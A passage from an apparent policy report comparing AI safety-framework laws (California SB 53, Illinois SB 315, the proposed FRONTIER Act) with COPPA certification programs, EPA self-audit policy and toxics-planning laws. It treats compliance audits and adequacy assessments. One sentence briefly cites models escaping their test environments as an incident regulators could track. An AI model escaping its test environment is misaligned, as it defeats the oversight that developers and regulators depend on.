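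The researchers identified 237 apps certified under the seven COPPA programs of the time. Of these, 24 (10.1%) sent location or contact information without consent, about double the rate in the full set of apps. The difference came mainly from apps that collected details of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is. Certified apps were about as likely as the others to send GPS coordinates or email addresses.

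The results differed widely between certifiers. Among apps certified by TRUSTe, 10 of 24 sent location or contact information. Among those certified by two other programs, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) and the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), only 2 of 109 did, a lower rate than in the full set. All the programs had to meet the same federal standard, so the quality of their reviews may explain much of the gap. The companies that joined each program may also have differed from the start. TRUSTe's 24 apps came from only seven companies, so one company's practices could account for several of the failures.

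Reyes and colleagues caution that some apps may have qualified for exemptions that the researchers couldn't see. They also suspect that many violations were unintentional, because developers often add advertising or analytics code from other companies without understanding what it collects. About a third of the certified apps sent identifying data to services whose terms prohibited their use in children's apps.

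A certifier could have found much of this by running the apps. The researchers' system could test about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones, and each program was supposed to review its members every year. A certifier that only read privacy policies and asked developers about their practices would probably have missed code that the developers didn't understand.

### TRUSTe's missed reviews

Regulators took action against TRUSTe twice for failing to check its customers properly. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies that held its seals between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, keep records of its COPPA work for ten years, and give the FTC more detailed information about that work every year. The FTC (2015) approved the final order in March 2015.

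The FTC brought this as a deception case because TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified companies every year. The case would have been harder if TRUSTe had promised to recertify them "periodically". A certifier therefore has some of the same reasons to be vague about its checks as a company does about its conduct.

In 2017, New York's attorney general settled with TRUSTe over its COPPA reviews. TRUSTe scanned its customers' websites for tracking software, but it allegedly failed to scan most or all of the children's pages on 32 customers' sites, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement* (2017). InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017) adds that TRUSTe accepted customers' assurances that the trackers on their sites complied with COPPA, without checking. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to scan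 more thoroughly. New York had earlier decided not to fine Hasbro, partly because Hasbro took part in TRUSTe's program, whose reviews the state later found badly deficient.

### Which websites bought seals

A lenient certifier may also attract untrustworthy customers, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known bank gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a website that sends spam could gain a great deal. If both can get the seal easily, the spammer is more likely to apply.

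Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested the idea on about half a million of the most popular websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor automatically gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to look for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference persisted after he controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

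In January 1998, TRUSTe had certified 28 sites, none of which was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. By January 2006, it had certified 1,554, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy by the same measurements. These figures assume that each site behaved in earlier years as it did later. Edelman argues that reputable companies gave the seal a good name, which less reputable ones could then exploit until the public noticed.

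TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that an average of 12% of applicants failed to get certified, and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. This may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Edelman's figures, because a certifier can reject an eighth of its applicants and still certify a group of sites that is worse than average if enough bad sites apply.

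A better objection is that the seal and SiteAdvisor measured different things. TRUSTe's seal covered privacy practices, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a sign of good business practices generally. If so, part of the problem was the standard itself, because TRUSTe could have checked every site perfectly and still certified spammers.

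BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter requirements and more detailed reviews, seems to have done better. By SiteAdvisor's data, 284 of BBBOnLine's 287 certified sites (99%) were trustworthy. But with only three untrustworthy sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's reviews were also slow, and it later closed the program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

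### Aristotle's removal and the 2025 rules

The FTC approved the first COPPA programs around 2000 and didn't remove one until 2021. Early that year, it warned Aristotle International, whose program it had approved in 2012, that the company might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle's response was inadequate, and the FTC's staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners could vote.

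Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" in programs funded by the companies they police. AI verifiers paid by developers would have the same conflict.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) later increased the agency's oversight of the programs. Their annual reports must now identify every member, describe the program's business model, and include copies of complaints that members broke the guidelines. Every three years, each program must also explain the technology it uses to assess members. Annual reviews must cover data security as well as privacy. One program, kidSAFE, objected that reviewing security was beyond its competence and would force it to raise fees. The FTC replied that small companies' security should be much cheaper to review, and noted that another program was already checking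 security.

The most useful change may be the requirement, in force since July 2025, that each program publish a list of the websites and services it has certified and update it every six months. Reyes and colleagues had to find most of their 237 apps by searching the web for seals and mentions in privacy policies, because only two of the seven programs published lists. Researchers could now repeat the study with a larger sample and see whether the certifiers have improved.

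The FTC decided against publishing the programs' reviews of individual companies. It was concerned about confidentiality, and also that publication could discourage programs from identifying problems or pressing for better practices. Coglianese and Lazer describe a company that avoided studying its operations for a similar reason. The FTC also agreed with the ESRB that programs shouldn't demand "perfection". A program needn't report a small problem if the member fixes it quickly and isn't disciplined.

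Some commenters again raised conflicts of interest, and one called the programs' desire for more members a "natural conflict". The ESRB denied that conflicts were inherent and pointed to the FTC's oversight. The FTC decided that the new reports would be enough and adopted no separate rule on conflicts. This decision seems optimistic given Levine's remarks four years earlier, because the reports depend heavily on information from the programs.

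### European codes of conduct

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also lets industry groups write rules, but gives companies a much smaller reward for following them. A trade association can draft a code of conduct that explains how the GDPR applies to its members' business. A national regulator approves the code if it contains sufficient safeguards. The regulator also accredits a separate body to monitor whether private companies follow the code, which must show that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. Belgium's regulator approved a code for cloud computing companies in 2021.

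A company can cite its participation in a code as evidence that it complies with the GDPR, and regulators take participation into account when they set fines. But a regulator can still find that the company broke the law, and people whose data it mishandled can still sue for compensation, so both have recourse if the code is weak or poorly monitored.

This gives companies less certainty than COPPA's safe harbor does, so they have less reason to join. The public also loses less when a certifier fails. If an accredited body had missed the trackers that TRUSTe missed, a regulator could still have fined the websites in full, even though they were members of a code.

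### Weak promises and weak checks

Poor checking did more damage in these schemes than lenient standards, except where companies set the standard themselves. With ordinary privacy policies, which companies write themselves, the main problem was what the policies promised. The FTC could inspect the second online shop every day without finding a broken promise about its "trusted partners".

The Safe Harbor's principles were reasonably demanding, and Commerce Department officials could have found most of the failures that Connolly reported by looking online. Letting companies write their own privacy policies mattered mainly because a missing or two-sentence policy gave the FTC little to enforce. The COPPA programs, by contrast, had FTC-approved guidelines to enforce. The apps that sent children's locations to advertisers appear to have violated both those guidelines and the federal rule, but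 the certifiers either didn't find out or didn't act. TRUSTe's general privacy seal had both weak requirements and poor enforcement, since it left out much of what users cared about and TRUSTe skipped many of its reviews.

A state could require an agency to approve each frontier AI developer's framework, but if nobody tested whether developers followed the approved text, the result could resemble the COPPA programs. Compliance would also be harder to check than it was for websites and apps. Connolly needed only public websites, and Reyes and colleagues could download the apps and run them. Outsiders can't see a developer's internal tests, or tell from a released model whether its developer tested it for ten days or nine.

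## Environmental laws that reward self-audits and self-written plans

Like the COPPA certifiers, environmental regulators need to know about things that mostly happen inside companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations and report them. Several states make factories write their own plans for using fewer toxic chemicals.

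EPA's penalty reductions differ from an AI safe harbor because they apply to violations of rules that the government wrote. EPA may forgive the penalty for a refinery that reports itself, but the refinery has to start obeying the rule, which stays as strict as before. Under SB 3444, the AI developer would have written the rule, so it could have avoided violations by writing a weaker one.

### EPA's Audit Policy

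EPA issued its Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. As EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) explains, a civil penalty has two parts. The economic benefit is what the company gained by breaking the rule, for example by putting off the purchase of a filter. The gravity-based penalty is everything above that, and it punishes the company according to how bad the violation was. EPA waives the whole gravity-based penalty for a company that meets nine conditions:

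- It found the violation through an environmental audit or through an organized system for preventing, detecting and correcting violations.
- It was looking voluntarily, and not carrying out monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days of the discovery.
- It did so before a government inspection, a citizens' lawsuit, an outside complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before a regulator was about to find the violation anyway.
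- It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm.
- It agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a repeat.
- It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five.
- The violation did no serious harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and did not break an order or settlement.
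- It cooperated with EPA.

A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions gets 75% off the gravity-based penalty. EPA also generally won't recommend criminal charges against such a company if it acted in good faith and sets up a system to prevent repeats. EPA can still recommend charges against individual employees, or against a company whose senior managers knew of the violation or deliberately ignored it.

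The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. EPA judges this by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, so a plant manager can't delay the start by refusing to believe a technician.

This policy gives companies less certainty than SB 3444 would have given AI developers. It is only guidance on how EPA settles cases, so EPA can depart from it and companies can't enforce it in court. Some companies asked for a binding regulation, but EPA declined, partly because a policy is easier to amend. The policy also covers only the government's penalties, so a refinery's neighbors can still sue the refinery for harming them.

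### Why EPA still collects the economic benefit

Suppose a factory has to install a $2 million filter in January but waits a year. If it can earn 6% on its money, the delay is worth about $120,000, and the factory also saves a year of running costs. When the factory reports the violation, EPA could waive a gravity-based penalty of $1 million and still collect the $120,000 and the saved running costs.

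EPA gives two reasons for this. Companies have more reason to comply on time if they can't keep the gains from complying late, just as taxpayers expect to pay interest on late taxes. Letting the late factory undercut competitors who bought their filters in January would also be unfair. EPA may waive this part too if the amount is insignificant.

California could use a similar policy to reduce the incentive SB 53 gives developers to make weaker promises. A developer that promised ten days of tests and stopped after nine could report the lapse within 21 days and run the missing tests. It would then owe only what it had gained by launching early. With less fear of a large fine for a single lapse, developers would have less reason to promise something easier than ten days. A rule against repeat violations would stop them from skipping the tenth day every time. But the policy would not affect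 a developer that had promised only one-hour tasks, since it would have no breach to report.

EPA withholds leniency when a violation has done serious damage or may have put people in imminent danger, while SB 3444 would have protected developers only after the largest disasters. EPA's approach seems more likely to encourage caution, because a company can get leniency only by finding the problem before it hurts many people.

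By 2000, EPA had never refused credit to a company under either the serious harm clause or the imminent danger clause. Companies may have rarely reported anything that serious, or EPA may have read the clauses narrowly, so it is unclear how strictly EPA applied the exclusion. A release of pollution did not by itself disqualify a company.

### When a company would rather not look

Companies worried that an audit could give the government evidence against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes their calls for protection from punishment for violations they found through self-audits. Without protection, a company might reasonably prefer not to know about its violations. The company Coglianese and Lazer describe avoided a study because a regulator might force it to fix what it found. A polluter also has to worry about paying a penalty for the years before it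 looked.

Suppose a violation has saved a company $200,000, correcting it will cost $300,000, and the gravity-based penalty would be $1 million. If an inspector finds the violation, the company pays all three amounts, or $1.5 million. If the company reports it and meets the Audit Policy's nine conditions, it avoids the gravity-based penalty but still pays the other $500,000.

| Chance that an inspector finds the violation | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of reporting without the Audit Policy | Cost of reporting with it |
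|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150,000 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| 33% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| 50% | $750,000 | $1.5 million | $500,000 |

The company would never report without the policy, but with it, reporting is cheaper than doing nothing once the chance of getting caught rises above one in three. If EPA also let the company keep the $200,000 economic benefit, the company would report at any chance above one in five. Collecting that money therefore probably means EPA gets fewer reports. But if EPA gave it up, a company could break a rule for years, keep the savings, and report itself just before it expected an inspection.

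A company that expects inspections to be rare has little reason to audit itself. It would not want to report any violation it found, and knowing about the violation could make its legal position worse, because companies remain criminally liable for consciously disregarding their obligations. They are also liable for willful blindness, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company chose not to look. SB 3444's recklessness threshold would have given AI developers a similar reason to avoid tests that might produce worrying results.

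The company could also correct the violation without telling anyone. In the example, this is cheaper than reporting if the chance that somebody later discovers the old violation is less than about 17%. The public still gets cleaner air or water, but neither EPA nor other companies learn from the mistake. Likewise, if an AI developer fixed a flaw in its safeguards without telling anyone, regulators and other developers wouldn't learn from it, and those developers might be releasing models with the same flaw.

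### Self-reporting depends on enforcement

Companies seem to have understood this calculation. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find and correct violations before inspectors did. More than half of the respondents said they would expand their audits in return for lower penalties. The survey asked about intentions, and companies had an obvious interest in telling regulators that lower penalties would help. But their answers fit the example, in which a company needs both a real chance of getting caught and a discount for coming forward.

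The federal government has recently relied more on rewards for self-auditing and less on the threat of enforcement. On December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, told staff to put "compliance first". *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) explains that this means making compliance the main goal, rather than pursuing long negotiations or aggressive enforcement. Crowell's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement Policy* notes that the agency emphasizes self-auditing and self-reporting, and that some analysts see a risk of leniency. By September 2026, *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) had described a retreat by EPA from protecting clean air and water, which critics feared would have lasting effects on public health.

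In the example, a company whose chance of getting caught fell from 50% to 10% would stop reporting, even though the discount hadn't changed. Some companies might report anyway because they expect a stricter administration later. The law firm Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* suggests that companies in Tennessee disclose violations while EPA keeps its current approach. That may be good advice for the firm's clients, but a policy that works mainly because companies expect it to end is an unreliable way to encourage self-reporting.

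SB 53 may have a similar weakness, because the attorney general depends heavily on employees to report breaches. A policy like EPA's would at least give a developer a reason to report a breach promptly, because it would lose the discount if an employee reported it first. California's whistleblower protections would then make self-reporting more attractive.

### What companies reported

By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. By fiscal 2006, the totals had reached about 4,000 organizations and 11,300 facilities, according to a note in the Japanese environment ministry's copy of EPA's policy. When EPA surveyed companies that had used the policy, 88% of those that replied said they would use it again and 84% said they would recommend it.

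These numbers are poor evidence that the policy made companies cleaner. Companies had an obvious reason to like a policy that waived their penalties, and the survey left out those that had decided not to report violations. Companies that audit themselves may also have been more careful from the start. To measure the policy's effect, researchers would have to compare later violations at companies that reported with those at similar companies that didn't. They would also need a way to detect violations without relying on the companies' own reports.

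The policy probably works best for violations that are cheap to correct, and less well for those that would take a new treatment plant to fix. EPA opened an online system for disclosures in 2015, and by 2018 it was receiving about 545 a year, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). More than half concerned the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell officials and the public about hazardous chemicals they hold or release. A missing report can be dangerous if firefighters arrive at a burning warehouse and don't know what is in it, but it is usually cheap to correct, and a company gives up very little by admitting to it.

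For violations of other environmental laws, EPA's system automatically sends the company a letter acknowledging its report. The agency screens the report for signs of crime or imminent danger, but it decides whether the company deserves a lower penalty only if it later considers taking action against it. A company may therefore wait years without knowing whether it qualifies.

### Secret audits and immunity

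Several states went further than EPA by creating a privilege for documents from regular environmental audits, which prevented opponents in lawsuits from demanding the documents or using them as evidence. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* adds that other states proposed immunity for companies that voluntarily reported and corrected their violations. EPA's 1995 policy was partly a response to these state efforts, though some people thought the policy didn't go far enough.

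A reasonable argument for a privilege is that an honest audit report lists a company's failings in its own words, so a company that expects opponents to read the report may ask for a vaguer one. EPA has promised since 1986 not to request audit reports routinely, but it may seek them if it has other evidence of a violation. The promise also doesn't bind anyone else who sues. A guide for companies, *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), still warns that examining one's own compliance carries some risk.

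But an audit privilege can hide what victims most need to know. Suppose an audit finds that a metal shop's cracked tank has leaked solvent into the groundwater for six years. Nearby families who have fallen ill would want to prove when the leak began, how far the solvent spread, and whether the shop knew. The audit report contains the answers, but if it is privileged, the families might have to drill their own wells and hire experts to find them.

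EPA opposed a legal privilege for environmental audits. It pointed out that an audit report may explain what caused a violation, how much harm it did, and how to prevent another. A privilege keeps this information from law enforcers and victims, even for the most serious violations. EPA also thought secrecy would make the public less willing to trust companies to police themselves. Federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize such a privilege in government investigations. In a 1990 case against the Dexter Corporation, a court in Connecticut wrote that a privilege would "effectively impede" EPA's ability to enforce the Clean Water Act.

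EPA objected to immunity because it prevented states from imposing penalties that matched the seriousness of a violation. But if a state only reduces penalties for companies that report themselves, EPA will generally defer to the state's decision, provided that the state's policy meets federal minimum requirements. EPA can still bring its own case if a violation is dangerous, criminal or repeated, or if it gives a company an advantage over competitors that obeyed the law.

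A privilege for AI developers' internal tests would do more damage if combined with a safe harbor like SB 3444's. The electricity company in the earlier example would need evidence that the developer was reckless or broke its protocol, and the best evidence would be in the developer's own records. Under the Audit Policy, by contrast, a company gets a lower penalty for telling the government more, and EPA publishes the terms of the settlements. EPA can also require a company to publish a description of its compliance system so that outsiders can judge whether it is adequate.

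### Factories that write their own plans

State pollution-planning laws are closer to AI safety frameworks, because the company writes the plan and chooses what goes into it. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the Massachusetts law to a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn in the early 1980s, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s, the activist group MassPIRG seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to prevent this, and the legislature unanimously passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989.

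The Act requires companies to study how toxic chemicals move through their factories, write plans for using less of them, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorized planner must certify that each plan meets the Act's criteria. But a company does not have to follow its plan, and the Act does not set a target for how much each company must reduce its use of toxic chemicals.

This last feature removes the incentive that SB 53 creates to write a weak plan. A Massachusetts factory risks no fine by writing that it could eliminate a solvent within two years, because it can later decide not to. It therefore has no legal reason to omit the idea or describe it vaguely. The obvious danger is that managers will write an impressive plan and then ignore it.

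Acushnet, a Massachusetts manufacturer, was one company that did act. It used to spend $20,000 a year on trichloroethylene, a toxic solvent, to clean oil from metal rings for car steering columns, then switched to a water-based cleaner that was cheaper and worked just as well. CommonWealth Beacon's *Chemical Reaction* quotes Jack Bailey, its director of environmental affairs, as saying that the Act "took us to the next level", although the company had already been committed to environmental planning.

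A company may need a law to make it save money because finding the savings takes work, as Coglianese and Nash explain in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. A manager who might save $20,000 a year on solvent, but would have to spend weeks looking for an alternative that may not exist, could reasonably do something else. Once the law has forced the manager to look, it is often easy to decide to use whatever turns up.

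### Bennear's comparison of states

Fourteen states adopted planning laws of this kind, mostly in the 1990s, so researchers could compare them with the other states. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants nationwide. She examined whether, compared with other plants, those covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more, did more to prevent pollution, or reported fewer chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' emissions.

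According to Coglianese and Nash, plants under the planning laws reduced their total releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than similar plants elsewhere. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by replacing a chemical instead of capturing it afterwards. This is the best evidence that a self-written plan can improve what companies do.

Bennear compared how much each group's emissions changed over time. If Massachusetts factories had always been cleaner than those in other states, a simple comparison of emissions would have made the law look more effective than it was. Her method reduced this problem but could not remove it, because states that pass planning laws may also have more active environmental groups, stricter inspectors, or industries that were about to modernize anyway.

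The emissions figures can overstate declines in releases. Factories calculate and report their own releases, but they have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount. If a factory's use falls just below the threshold, its releases of that chemical look as if they have dropped to zero. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that included Bennear's study, describes a companion paper that found up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could be a result of factories dropping below the thresholds. The companion paper also found that a ranking of factories into four groups by reported releases could be wrong 45% of the time.

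This doesn't mean that 40% of Bennear's effect is false, because the distortion would largely cancel out in her comparison of states if factories everywhere dropped below the thresholds at the same rate. But a planning law gives factories an extra reason to get below a threshold, since doing so may also exempt them from planning. If they responded by cutting their use of a chemical from just above the threshold to just below it, the law would have reduced pollution by less than the data suggest.

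*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that giving regulators better means of monitoring pollution could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether they can check the reports. A factory that has been underreporting may start reporting accurately, and its reported releases would then rise even though its actual emissions had not changed. Total pounds released are also a rough measure of danger, because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

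### Where planning did less

Other environmental programs produced weaker results. Coglianese and Nash summarize a survey of 3,200 factories by Richard Andrews and his collaborators. It compared suppliers whose customers required them to adopt an environmental management system, meaning formal procedures for setting and checking environmental goals, with companies without one. The suppliers' managers reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but not in other areas. These improvements were self-reported, and a manager who had spent a year building such a system might be inclined to believe it had worked.

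The Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary EPA program for metal finishers, began in 1998, and about 300 companies joined. Jason Scott Johnston found that this was only a small share of the industry, and that many of the companies' environmental improvements had come before the program existed. The program had seemed successful at first because its members had reduced their environmental impact considerably since 1992. An AI regulator could likewise credit a law with safety practices that developers had adopted years before it took effect.

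Environmental management systems can improve procedures without improving outcomes. A British study that Coglianese and Nash describe found that facilities with such systems kept better records and trained their workers better, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions than similar facilities without them. Several American studies linked the systems to lower emissions, but companies that adopt them voluntarily may already care more about the environment, and others adopt them under pressure. Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company, introduced its system after EPA sued it over air pollution, so the lawsuit may have caused much of the improvement that followed.

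Under EPA's National Environmental Performance Track, which began in 2000, a factory chose improvements in four areas, such as water or energy use, and made them at its own pace. In return, it got public recognition and an exemption from routine inspections. But it first had to comply with every environmental law, show a record of doing more than the law required, and have an outside party verify its management system. A factory that chose modest goals therefore still had to meet ordinary emission limits.

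### Could planning laws work for AI?

Massachusetts made planning compulsory, so a careless factory couldn't opt out. The factories that Bennear studied also had to report their emissions, which let neighbors and regulators compare emissions from year to year. The planning laws gave factories no immunity for producing a plan, so a weak plan didn't protect them from lawsuits or other environmental rules. In Massachusetts, a certified planner also checked the plan, and industry knew that activists had nearly won a ban. Bennear's results don't show how much each condition mattered, because the laws combined several of them.

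SB 53 shares some of these conditions, since it requires the largest developers to write a framework and gives them no protection from negligence claims for doing so. SB 3444 would have made the framework optional and granted immunity to developers who wrote one, so Bennear's study offers almost no support for that bill.

Neither law has an equivalent of the emissions data. A chemical plant's releases this year show fairly well whether its plan is working, but an AI developer that has caused no catastrophe may be careful or lucky. A state could collect figures on smaller incidents, such as models escaping their test environments. But a developer that monitored its models closely would find more incidents than one that didn't, and would look worse unless somebody checked both developers' reports.

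Like Coglianese and Lazer, Stavins and Miller expect planning rules to be most useful when risks are hard to measure, as they are for frontier AI. But researchers can only show that planning works where they can measure the risk, so their best evidence comes from a setting quite unlike those where planning should, in theory, help most.

Accident planning at chemical plants is a closer comparison, because it also deals with rare disasters. Under the Clean Air Act, facilities that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals must assess their risks and write procedures to prevent accidents. Paul Kleindorfer's analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities found that economic, regulatory and community factors all affected accident and injury rates. These findings can help identify which plants need attention, but the analysis did not test whether writing the plans prevented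 accidents. One participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash report on guessed that the paperwork took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Planning also helps companies find cheap improvements more than it leads them to make expensive ones. Many participants at the conference thought that the largest environmental gains required heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead to either. An AI developer required to study its own safety might well discover the equivalent of Acushnet's cleaner, such as a monitoring tool that also catches ordinary software bugs. It would be much less likely to decide to delay a profitable model by six months.

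## Checking that a framework is followed and checking that it is adequate

A government that lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks can have an outsider check them. A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether following it would reduce the risk enough. Illinois has chosen compliance audits. A bill in Congress would add adequacy assessments for the largest developers, and in Europe a regulator can judge adequacy itself.

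Suppose an auditor visits the developer that promised one-hour hacking tests, finds dated records of the tests for every model, and reports full compliance. The auditor then visits the developer that promised ten days of tests and has to report a deviation because testing stopped after nine. Someone assessing adequacy would probably prefer the second developer, because one-hour tasks reveal little about a model that can carry out attacks lasting several days.

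Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two kinds of check to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student answered the question, but has to work much harder to judge whether the argument is sound.

A compliance audit can also reward a weak framework. A short list of easy promises costs little to audit and rarely produces an embarrassing finding. Customers may take a clean report as a sign of safety. Judges may too, since they have often accepted employers' policies without examining them closely.

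Audits make frameworks more honest. In the earlier economic example, the developer's actual precautions averaged 0.5 and its reputation depended on its published text. If only 20% of breaches were discovered, this developer would do best to promise perfect safety and pay when caught. If an auditor raised the share to 50%, its best promise would fall to about 0.35, and at 90% to about 0.31. The audit stops the developer from misleading its readers, but it also makes the promises more modest and leaves the actual precautions unchanged.

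### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of California's SB 53, including the ten topics that a framework must cover. It also requires an annual independent audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

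The auditor checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks, including whether the framework covers all ten topics, whether the developer published the required reports on its models, and whether it kept its promises. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The word "substantially" could help the developer that stopped on day nine, since an auditor might treat one missing day as minor.

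Under one of the ten topics, the developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. But the auditor only has to confirm that the developer carried out the review it described, and doesn't have to decide whether the developer reached the right conclusion. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to improve compliance with the Act, which doesn't set a required level of safety.

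The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if these officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, so they might need other legal powers to find out what the developer removed.

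Under the Illinois Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, whether a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework. These sums are small for companies of this size. The published report may matter more to them, because it could give customers or journalists a list of broken promises. The Act also leaves victims' other legal remedies intact, so a plaintiff could use a report of skipped tests as evidence of carelessness.

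While the bill was in committee, Ninia Linero, representing the technology industry group TechNet, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Daily Herald reported. Lawmakers later clarified auditors' qualifications and what an audit should include.

The objection would be stronger against an adequacy assessment, but it applies to SB 315 whenever a framework is vague. An auditor can check whether a company tested for the number of days it promised. If the framework promises "appropriate" testing, the auditor must either decide what was appropriate, which is a judgment about adequacy, or accept the company's view. Most auditors would probably accept it, since the Act gives them no standard to cite against it. Developers that want a clean report therefore have another reason to write vague frameworks.

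A bill in the New York State Senate would also have an outside verifier check whether a large developer follows its own framework.

### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and delays only two of the main duties. Law firms summarize this timetable differently. Wilson Sonsini (2026) told clients that most provisions take effect on that date. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) emphasizes that many substantive obligations begin in 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that "certain obligations", including the audit, begin then.

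| Duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| File a statement identifying the company, its owners and its contacts, and pay a fee | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | January 1, 2027 |
| Avoid false or misleading statements; protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2027 |
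| Write, publish and follow a framework | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, if later |

All three law firms are therefore roughly right, but the duties that start in 2028 are the ones that matter most for self-written frameworks.

The Act leaves unclear whether Illinois can fine a developer in 2027 for breaking a framework it wrote for California. The attorney general could argue that it can, because the penalty for failing to comply with one's "own frontier AI framework" has no delayed date and the Act defines such a framework broadly enough to include a California one. The developer would reply that Illinois imposes no duty to follow a framework until 2028, which seems the more natural reading. No audit under the Act is due before 2028, so it will be some time before anyone can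 tell whether these audits find much.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a much larger proposal. In June they circulated a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It already included audits and assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers' safety practices. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption of state laws.

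The sponsors then wrote a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, with narrower preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework, follow it and hire a compliance auditor every year. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must do all this and retain an IVO to assess whether the framework is adequate.

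A company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and spending thresholds. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and so avoid the adequacy assessment. He suggests that passing either threshold should be enough.

The bill would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write minimum requirements for all frameworks and require an annual review of them. A demanding rule could do a lot to prevent weak frameworks. For example, if it required hacking tests at least as long as the attacks that current models can complete, a developer could no longer choose one-hour tasks. Such a rule would also be less likely to go out of date than a test written into a statute, because the Under Secretary could update it without waiting for Congress.

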